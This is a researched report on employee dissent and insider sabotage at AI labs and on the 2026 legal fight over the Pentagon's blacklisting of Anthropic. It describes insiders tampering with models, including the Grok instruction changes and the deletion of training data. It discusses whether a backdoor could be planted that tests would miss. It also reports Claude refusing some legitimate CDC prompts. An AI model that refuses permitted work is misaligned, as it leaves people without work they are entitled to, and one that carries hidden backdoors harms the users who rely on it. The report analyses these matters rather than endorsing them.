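Ambrose and colleagues also found that saboteurs generally targeted whoever had treated them unjustly. In *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment*, a study of 358 customer service representatives, Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker (2008) found that staff whom customers had treated unfairly were more likely to sabotage customers, even after allowing for unfairness inside the company. But these staff were avenging themselves, and it is uncertain whether anger on behalf of strangers leads to the same behaviour.

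Like the insider case files, this research may miss quiet damage. *Two Images Of Workplace Sabotage* (Seabright, Ambrose and Schminke, 2011) describes one familiar picture of sabotage, in which outrage at mistreatment leads to a single extreme act.

Charness and Levine (2010) asked people when they consider it acceptable for an employee to harm others at work, partly because retaliation usually breaks rules and is therefore hard to observe in real workplaces. They write that some of the most insightful accounts of it come from newspaper reports and collections of anecdotes.

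### What AI professionals have said about military work

According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), most earlier surveys of AI researchers collected forecasts of technical progress. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (2020) reports on a survey about military work from spring 2020. Aiken, Kagan and Page ran it at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. They emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies and received 160 replies, a response rate of 4%.

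About 38% of respondents felt positive about working on a department-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative, according to a later CSET article.

Opinions depended heavily on how the work would be used. Each respondent read about one of five hypothetical contracts that their employer might bid for. Of the 21 who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on the project. Of the 19 who read about headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle, eight (42%) were willing. With so few respondents, the true share for the headsets could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. The difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was still too large to attribute to chance.

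When respondents gave reasons against such work in their own words, 59% mentioned doing harm, such as killing, mass surveillance or weapons that act without human control. More than half of respondents said they would be more willing if the work provided a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, or if the money paid only for basic research. About 40% said the same of defensive projects and of stronger commitments on safety or privacy.

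Aiken and colleagues then asked what respondents would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. Across all five contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. For the battlefield contracts, avoiding the work was the most common choice, and some respondents would also raise concerns with a superior. Very few considered resigning, joining a public protest or publicly criticising the bid. The list of actions didn't include sabotage or deliberately poor work, so the survey can't show how many people would consider either.

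The low response rate makes all these figures uncertain. Respondents resembled the wider group of AI professionals in location, type of work and size of employer, and removing references to national security from the invitation did not discernibly change the response rate. But strong objectors might have been more or less willing to reply than their colleagues. If they were half as likely to reply, the true share of people who felt extremely negative would be about 13% instead of 7%. If they were twice as likely, it would be under 4%.

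People who had worked on projects for the department were more positive about it. Experience may have reassured them, or people who distrusted the department may have avoided such jobs. The survey can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether a lab could win over objectors by telling them more about a customer. Of all respondents, 59% were not at all familiar with any specific AI project that the department funded.

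In 2021 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, surveyed software engineers and other technical staff about possible military uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* describes which findings the two surveys share and how their sampling and design differ. Both surveys took place years before Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War and covered a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs, so they are a poor guide to what engineers at those labs now think of working for the department.

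### From objection to action

Many people who oppose a task still do it. In the envelope experiment, two-thirds of the students working for the candidate they opposed completed letters for him. They may have wanted to please the experimenters, or thought that a few letters would make no difference to the election. An engineer who makes one small part of a large system can reason the same way.

Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. It is easy to say that you would resign, but actually resigning may mean giving up shares and moving house. A respondent who says they would do nothing about a hypothetical headset contract might react very differently to a news report that the customer had used a model they had worked on to select people for arrest.

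Sabotage is especially hard to measure with surveys. Someone who has damaged a defence project would have to admit to a possible crime, perhaps to a stranger by email. Other people don't think of what they did as sabotage. An engineer who noticed a fault and didn't fix it may remember being too busy to do so.

Survey researchers can protect respondents by using randomised response. Each person is asked whether they have committed sabotage and secretly tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't show that a particular person committed sabotage. If nobody had, about 50% would answer "yes". If 4% had, about 52% would, because half of the 4% would toss tails and truthfully answer "yes".

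The protection makes estimates less precise. With 1,000 respondents, an estimate of 4% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so it would be consistent with no sabotage. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 38,000 respondents. Even then, the technique works only if people trust it and follow the instructions.

The procurement study and the envelope experiment are also limited guides to the behavior of highly paid engineers who can find another job. Civil servants rarely leave when a president they oppose takes office. Spenkuch and colleagues found that the balance of parties in the career civil service hardly changed with the presidency, and that officials from the opposing party were no more likely to be moved out of Washington. They note that private companies might reassign such workers more easily or lose them altogether, so they leave open whether disagreement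 does more damage in government or in business.

AI professionals seem to act on their objections earlier than civil servants do. Some respondents to the CSET survey said concerns about the department had affected their past decisions, most often about where to work or which projects to join. If objectors avoid or leave military projects, fewer of the people on them will work half-heartedly, and the average loss of effort should be smaller than in the civil service.

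A smaller average loss doesn't necessarily mean less danger. Suppose 20 engineers in a team of 100 object to a contract, and one of the 20 is prepared to sabotage the work. If 15 of the 20 leave, the potential saboteur may well be among the five who remain, because someone who wants to stop the project from within has a reason to stay. The team's output per person would probably improve after the departures, so a manager looking at it would see no reason to worry.

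## Protest, resignation and tampering at AI companies since 2018

In CSET's 2020 survey, very few AI professionals expected to resign or protest in public over an unwelcome military contract. Thousands of employees at Google and OpenAI have protested real contracts, and a small number have resigned. A few insiders at AI companies have also tampered with models or training data, but none is known to have done so because of how customers used the product.

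### Google's military work in 2018

Google helped the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees urged the company to abandon it, according to *Google engineers refused to make tool for military contracts* (Naseer, 2018). iTWire's *Google coders refuse to build tech for military projects* reported that a dozen resigned in May 2018.

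Earlier that year, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which isolates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts, and the engineers didn't think the company should help the government wage war. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) relied on four current and former employees. One person said Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, had agreed to postpone the feature, and another said the group had reduced its scope.

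The engineers told their superiors what they would not build and let them decide what to do about it. iTWire's summary of the story changed "scope" to "effectiveness", which makes the engineers sound like saboteurs.

Colleagues called the engineers the "Group of Nine". Employees told Bloomberg that the group's refusal helped set off the larger protests that forced executives to let the Maven contract expire, according to Gulf Times' version of the story, *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*. These employees admired the group, so they may have overstated its influence. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

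The protesters kept Google out of analyzing drone images, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The protest therefore succeeded for engineers who wanted no part in drone surveillance, but not for those who wanted to prevent it.

Google's promises didn't last either. In February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles. By April 2026 it had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and had made its Gemini models available to three million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web.

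### Letters across company lines

In February 2026 the Department of War was pressing Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of its models, and was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

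The signers believed the department was using each company's fear that its rivals would agree to its terms. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes them as saying this works only "if none of us know where the others stand". A Google manager who expects OpenAI to accept a deal may see little point in refusing one. If hundreds of OpenAI's staff publicly oppose a deal, that manager has some reason to think OpenAI might refuse too.

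On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on the open letter. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half the signers were anonymous. Nolan reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft published a similar appeal, which also covered future Pentagon contracts with the AI labs those companies invest in.

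On 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, the outcome the signers had warned against.

On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, a court submission from people outside the case, in support of Anthropic's lawsuits. They signed as individuals and included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They argued that punishing Anthropic would make the United States less competitive in AI.

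The brief also affected Google's own dealings with the Pentagon. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes a New York Times report that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after the 2018 protests. The brief added to their concern that Google might withdraw again. The Maven protest damaged no product, but eight years later it still made some officials doubt that Google was a dependable supplier.

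### Dissent and a resignation at OpenAI

A current OpenAI employee told CNN anonymously that many colleagues accepted working with the government but thought the company had rushed its Pentagon contract. Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* also describes researchers who criticised the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin wrote that he didn't think the deal was worth it, and later that he was proud to work somewhere people could speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, asked for independent lawyers to examine the contract.

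Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered questions in public the day after the announcement, and two days later he said the company had changed the contract to rule out surveillance uses more clearly. The new wording he posted did not mention autonomous weapons. At a staff meeting he called the rush a mistake but said OpenAI could not judge individual military operations.

Outside critics had also attacked the contract, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to employees. Still, the employees got a quick answer and part of what they wanted.

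Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned about a week after the company announced its Pentagon AI deal. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits, but she had no complaint about particular executives and accepted that AI has an important role in national security. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

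Some early reports called her the head of robotics. OpenAI corrected this in a statement added to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), saying that she was responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, and that others led the division and its engineering. Her resignation publicly embarrassed OpenAI, but given her role, it probably did little to hinder the supply of language models to the Pentagon.

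### A researcher's campaign at Google DeepMind

Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about three months trying to change his employer's policy before he left. He began in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department. He emailed three of the company's most senior executives and got no reply. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he widened his campaign to include military contracts.

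Turner thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but might give way to a few people it couldn't easily replace. He focused on Dean, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 employees signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that allowed such weapons or mass surveillance.

Turner found some of the signers by writing privately to people who had reacted with a heart to his messages in an internal discussion channel. He understood that Google disliked open organising in such channels. He hid part of his campaign from managers, but he didn't tamper with Google's products, and he put his demands to executives under his own name.

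He also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for a contract that Google could offer the Pentagon. The contract required human control over targeting and the use of force, and barred Google's AI from sifting bulk data to profile people who were not already specific subjects of investigation. A seven-member board would advise on military contracts, and if executives overruled it, all AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report.

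Over lunch in March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the board, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. They passed Turner to members of their teams, who said an answer would take months.

In late April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to refuse classified military work. Turner, who also signed, puts the final number of signatories above 600. According to The Next Web, the signatories argued that Google couldn't monitor how the Pentagon used its models on isolated classified networks and would have to trust the Pentagon's account. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter on 27 April.

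News that Google had signed the contract came out the same day. According to press reports Turner quotes, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust safety settings at the government's request. It also says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner argues that this wording is not binding, because the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. He then resigned, and was unemployed when he published his account.

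Turner's account is one-sided, as he partly acknowledges. He leaves out the content of private conversations and asks readers to bear in mind that they can't check his descriptions. He believes Dean never threatened to resign, but infers this mainly from the weakness of the final contract. Dean left Google in August to start a company with colleagues, and spoke of the fun and freedom of doing so. Turner found no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

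Google's internal checks sometimes worked. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Records seen by Bloomberg, which Turner quotes, show that the decision followed an ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. The company hid its objection without harming anyone's product, as an engineer does by asking for a transfer "to learn something new".

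In the formal models, an objector who mainly wants to stop a project gets little relief from quitting and has more reason to consider sabotage. Turner mainly wanted to stop the deal, but he tried persuasion and left when it failed. This is only one case, and someone willing to publish a long account under his own name was probably unlikely to choose a covert method.

### Why the later protests achieved less

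| Action | What objectors did or asked for | Number of people | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven protest, 2018 | Asked Google to leave the project | About 4,000 protesters; a dozen resigned | Let the contract expire and published principles |
| Air-gap refusal, 2018 | Declined to build the feature | Nine | Postponed it or reduced its scope |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Asked Google and OpenAI to refuse surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | Both companies signed deals; OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance |
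| Petition to Dean, 2026 | Asked him to stop any deal that crossed the same limits | About 250 | Dean signed the brief for Anthropic; Google signed a deal |
| Kalinowski's resignation, 2026 | Left, and said the limits needed more deliberation | One | OpenAI defended the deal |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Asked Google to refuse classified work | More than 600 | Signed the deal |

The 2026 protesters asked their companies to take a bigger risk than Google faced in 2018, when it could give up Maven and lose little more than the contract. By March 2026 the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms, and other companies that refused could expect similar treatment. Rivals had also accepted the Pentagon's terms, so a company that refused them would lose business without denying the military a capable model.

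The 2026 protesters also had less to withhold. The nine cloud engineers could refuse to build a feature, and Google couldn't sell it until someone built it. Gemini and OpenAI's models already existed, so the companies could have supplied them even if every signer had stopped work that day. Most objectors could only refuse to work on future versions, which is a serious threat only if they are hard to replace. It therefore made sense for Turner to concentrate on Dean, although this left his campaign dependent on one man.

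### Tampering for other reasons

There is no public evidence that any of these protesters secretly damaged anything. The known tampering at AI companies has come from people who had other motives or whose motives are not public.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy about how the company allocated computing resources. ByteDance said its commercial products were unaffected and that reports it had lost tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. In December a paper with him as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If the reports about his motive are right, he resembles the skilled and resentful saboteurs in the older cases.

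In 2025, people at Elon Musk's company xAI twice changed the Grok chatbot's instructions without approval. In February, users found that Grok was instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had worked at OpenAI and had thought the change would help.

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had evaded its review process and told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks on changes to them and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't say who had made the change or why.

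The May change is the closest of these incidents to tampering on principle, because it may have come from political conviction. That conviction would have been about South Africa, though, rather than about how customers use Grok. The episode also shows how easily users can detect clumsy tampering, since the chatbot kept changing the subject.

A Chinese court has sent another insider to prison, an engineer surnamed Wang who worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company. In August 2026 China's top prosecutors' office publicised what it called Beijing's first criminal case of damaging an AI model, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). In the summer of 2024 Wang's department told staff three times to move their files to new servers, because it was about to lose the right to use the old ones. Wang confirmed receiving the messages.

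On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his account, which still worked. He found nothing from his own department, so he started deleting the files of the department that made AI games, and went home. The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. By then it had erased 89 terabytes, including years of training material and models that the company had built to generate 3D objects and render images.

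Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance run models on the company's computers, and concluded that he was clearing space for the models. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, about $30,000. A higher court rejected his appeal.

He acted for private gain, but an engineer with a moral objection could have used the same access just as well. The company had announced that his department would lose its rights to the old servers, but it left him able to delete another team's work there. The company took 17 hours to notice the loss of an enormous quantity of data, and it would probably have taken much longer to notice changes to a few files.

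### An alleged listening device at OpenAI

Federal prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, with secretly intercepting conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided the case. He is not accused of sabotage, and nothing in the public allegations suggests that he had a moral objection to OpenAI's work.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Prosecutors allege that a hidden camera later filmed Alfozan, the employee accused of planting the device, checking it. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about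 the man*, citing the criminal complaint, reported that investigators found no files on the device's memory card.

Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations, some of which may contain trade secrets. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) also reports their claim that he was in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government. The indictment of 27 October charges him with interception, not with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private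 recordings* (2026).

In late November a magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. He was to pay half, and three friends would guarantee the rest (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

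### Estimating a rate from no confirmed cases

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of morally motivated sabotage at a frontier lab, and Emil Michael cited none when he warned of rogue developers. Statisticians can still use the rule of three to estimate how common such sabotage might be.

Suppose each year of work by one employee carries the same small chance r of a case coming to light, and cases are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no cases in N person-years is then about e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/N, there would be less than about a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so statisticians treat 3/N as an upper limit with 95% confidence. The same rule gave the limit of about 6% for the 49 Secret Service cases, since 3/49 is 0.061.

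If frontier labs have accumulated 20,000 person-years, for example from 5,000 people working for four years, the limit is 3/20,000, or 1.5 cases per 10,000 employees a year. Even at that low rate, a lab with 5,000 staff could have three cases every four years.

This limit covers only sabotage that somebody would have discovered and made public. Nobody knows what share of cases becomes public, but if it is one in ten, the limit for all sabotage is ten times higher, at 15 per 10,000 employees a year. The same lab could then have seven or eight cases a year.

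The average also includes all employees, though most have no strong objection to a customer or lack the access to alter a model. If one in twenty has both the objection and the access, only 1,000 of the 20,000 person-years count, and the limit for those people is 0.3% a year. If only a tenth of cases become public, the limit rises to 3% a year, or about one in 33 of those people.

Much of the record also predates the contracts that people now object to. OpenAI signed its classified deal in February 2026, and Google signed its deal in April. If 5,000 employees had worked under such deals for six months, that would be 2,500 person-years, and the upper limit would be 12 publicly known cases per 10,000 employees a year, eight times the limit for the full 20,000 person-years.

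## The Pentagon's sabotage claim against Anthropic and the court rulings

The Department of War defended its blacklisting of Anthropic in two federal courts in 2026. There was no confirmed case of moral sabotage at a frontier lab, so the department had to base its argument on what Anthropic might do. A judge in San Francisco found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under a statute that it read as covering openly declared restrictions as well as sabotage.

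### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

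In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei justified the limits by how the models behave, but Anthropic also told the court that dropping them would "contradict our deeply held values", so its objection was partly moral. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

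On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the provision. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the use of the act implied that it was essential to it.

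Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the department, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

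### Michael's four pages

The department's whole written case for calling Anthropic a risk was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have made the assessment. Michael said his office had taken over such work for AI, but the department hadn't changed the regulations.

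Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or "alter the behavior of the model . . . in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that the department would have to rely on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

In his account, the risk grew during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation.

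Michael's later declarations to the court make two of these points look weaker. The "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department there that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably find that unworkable. But the company was describing how the department could get permission to break a contractual rule, and had no switch that it needed to press before the department could act.

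The questioning was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The record doesn't show whether the executive's worry was moral, legal or technical, and it contains no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

### Three fears with different evidence

Michael's public remarks, his memorandum and the department's court filings covered three possible dangers. They involve different people and need different evidence.

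| Claim | Who argued it | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| A lone employee might secretly damage Claude | Michael, on the All-In podcast | No incident and no suspect |
| Anthropic's leaders might disable Claude or secretly alter it | The department, in the memorandum and in court | No attempt or plan, and no way into a delivered model; future versions less certain |
| Claude's built-in refusals already alter the product | The department; the appeals court's majority agreed | Anthropic said openly that it builds restrictions into Claude |

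Michael's most vivid fear was a rogue developer who might "poison the model," but the department didn't try to prove that threat in Lin's court. When its lawyers wrote of "model poisoning" there, they named the company as the culprit. Lin's account of the memorandum and the briefs includes no allegation against any individual engineer, so she had no reason to decide how likely a rogue developer was.

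Evidence about a company is also a poor guide to its employees. Anthropic's position in a contract negotiation may suggest what its managers would do next, but a lone saboteur would be deceiving those managers too. The department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, with both limits already in force. The clearance is good evidence that officials once trusted the organisation, but not that every engineer there would accept a later contract.

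The claim about Anthropic's leaders changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that they "would alter or even shut off DoW's use of Claude" before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he omitted this claim and discussed only the danger from new versions of the model. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

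Anthropic's evidence, which the department did not rebut, explains why they gave up the point. After Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't drift by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before the department approves it for use.

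The department's remaining argument was that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". This is technically more plausible, because whoever trains the next model can influence how it behaves. Lin answered that the department decides when to deploy a new version, and that it had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that existing tests would find a planted fault. Officials had also audited the Anthropic software they already had and didn't claim to have found tampering.

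Her conclusion about the tests rests partly on evidence from Anthropic's own executives that the department didn't contest, so nobody had to show that the tests would catch a carefully hidden backdoor. If one prompt in a million triggered a fault, testers who tried 10,000 typical prompts would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. But the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin observed that many defence software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The only remaining difference was that the department said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

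The claim about refusals doesn't depend on anyone acting in secret. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, and the commercial version also has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The two disputed limits were contract terms. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see whether the department complied with them. The department could therefore have broken the contract without Claude stopping it. Claude could also refuse a request that the contract allowed.

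Something like this had already happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. The record contains no sign that the agency suspected malice. The episode is still the best concrete evidence for the department's complaint, because the model's built-in caution interfered with legitimate government work.

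### Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute.

The statute in Lin's case, 10 USC 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". In its own 2012 instructions, the department had described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin found that the department had no "articulable basis" to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or insisting stubbornly on its terms.

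She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had told Congress that no milder measure would work, but he did not include the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires.

Lin doubted that officials believed their own account of the danger. Two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael had told Amodei that a deal was close. In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. A government that expects a company to poison its software doesn't normally behave this way. Officials may have wanted the product badly enough to keep bargaining with a supplier they distrusted, but the department offered no evidence to explain the contradiction.

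Lin struck down the designation under this statute, along with the wider bans covering federal agencies and military contractors. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also didn't give Anthropic a right to sell to the military, and Lin said repeatedly that the department could choose another AI company.

### The appeals court and the word "manipulate"

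Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under 41 USC 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. Anthropic challenged that designation in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which refused in April to suspend it while the case went on. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

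On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Much of the case depended on how this statute's definition of supply-chain risk differs from the one in the statute Lin considered.

| | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
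| What they might do it to | A national security system | Covered information-technology products |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority; the dissenting judge disagreed |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin struck down the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" doesn't always imply bad intent. In this sense, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain things. According to the National Law Review, the judges thought the wording of section 3252 pointed more clearly to hostile intent and accepted that Lin had reasonably found no such intent.

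The majority took care not to accuse Anthropic of sabotage. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. The majority said the department had "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract.

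Katsas was also troubled by "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is a fear about reliability, closer to the refusals at the disease-control agency than to the remote shutdown that Michael had first described.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind. Similarly, a rule against "kicking, punching or otherwise touching" an opponent probably doesn't forbid shaking hands. She wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

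According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition. The summary probably omits the word "not", because this wording contradicts both the quotation and the National Law Review's account, and would mean she agreed with the majority on the main question.

Some of the statute's wording supports the majority's reading. Congress had the older definition available when it wrote the newer one, and it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". One item in the newer list, extracting data, also doesn't mention motive. But nearly every supplier controls how its product works. The National Law Review points out that, under the ruling, the government could designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it can send out updates. It seems unlikely that Congress meant a law about supply-chain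 threats to cover so much.

### Where the two courts disagree

The appeals court majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The two rulings are compatible on sabotage because Lin found no reason to expect a secret attack, and the appeals court did not need such a reason to uphold the designation.

The rulings are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. The appeals court found that the department removed Anthropic over the contract dispute, not over its public statements, and noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation. Lin used similar history to reach the opposite conclusion. The two limits had been in force for years without anyone calling them a security risk, and officials raised that possibility only after the argument became public.

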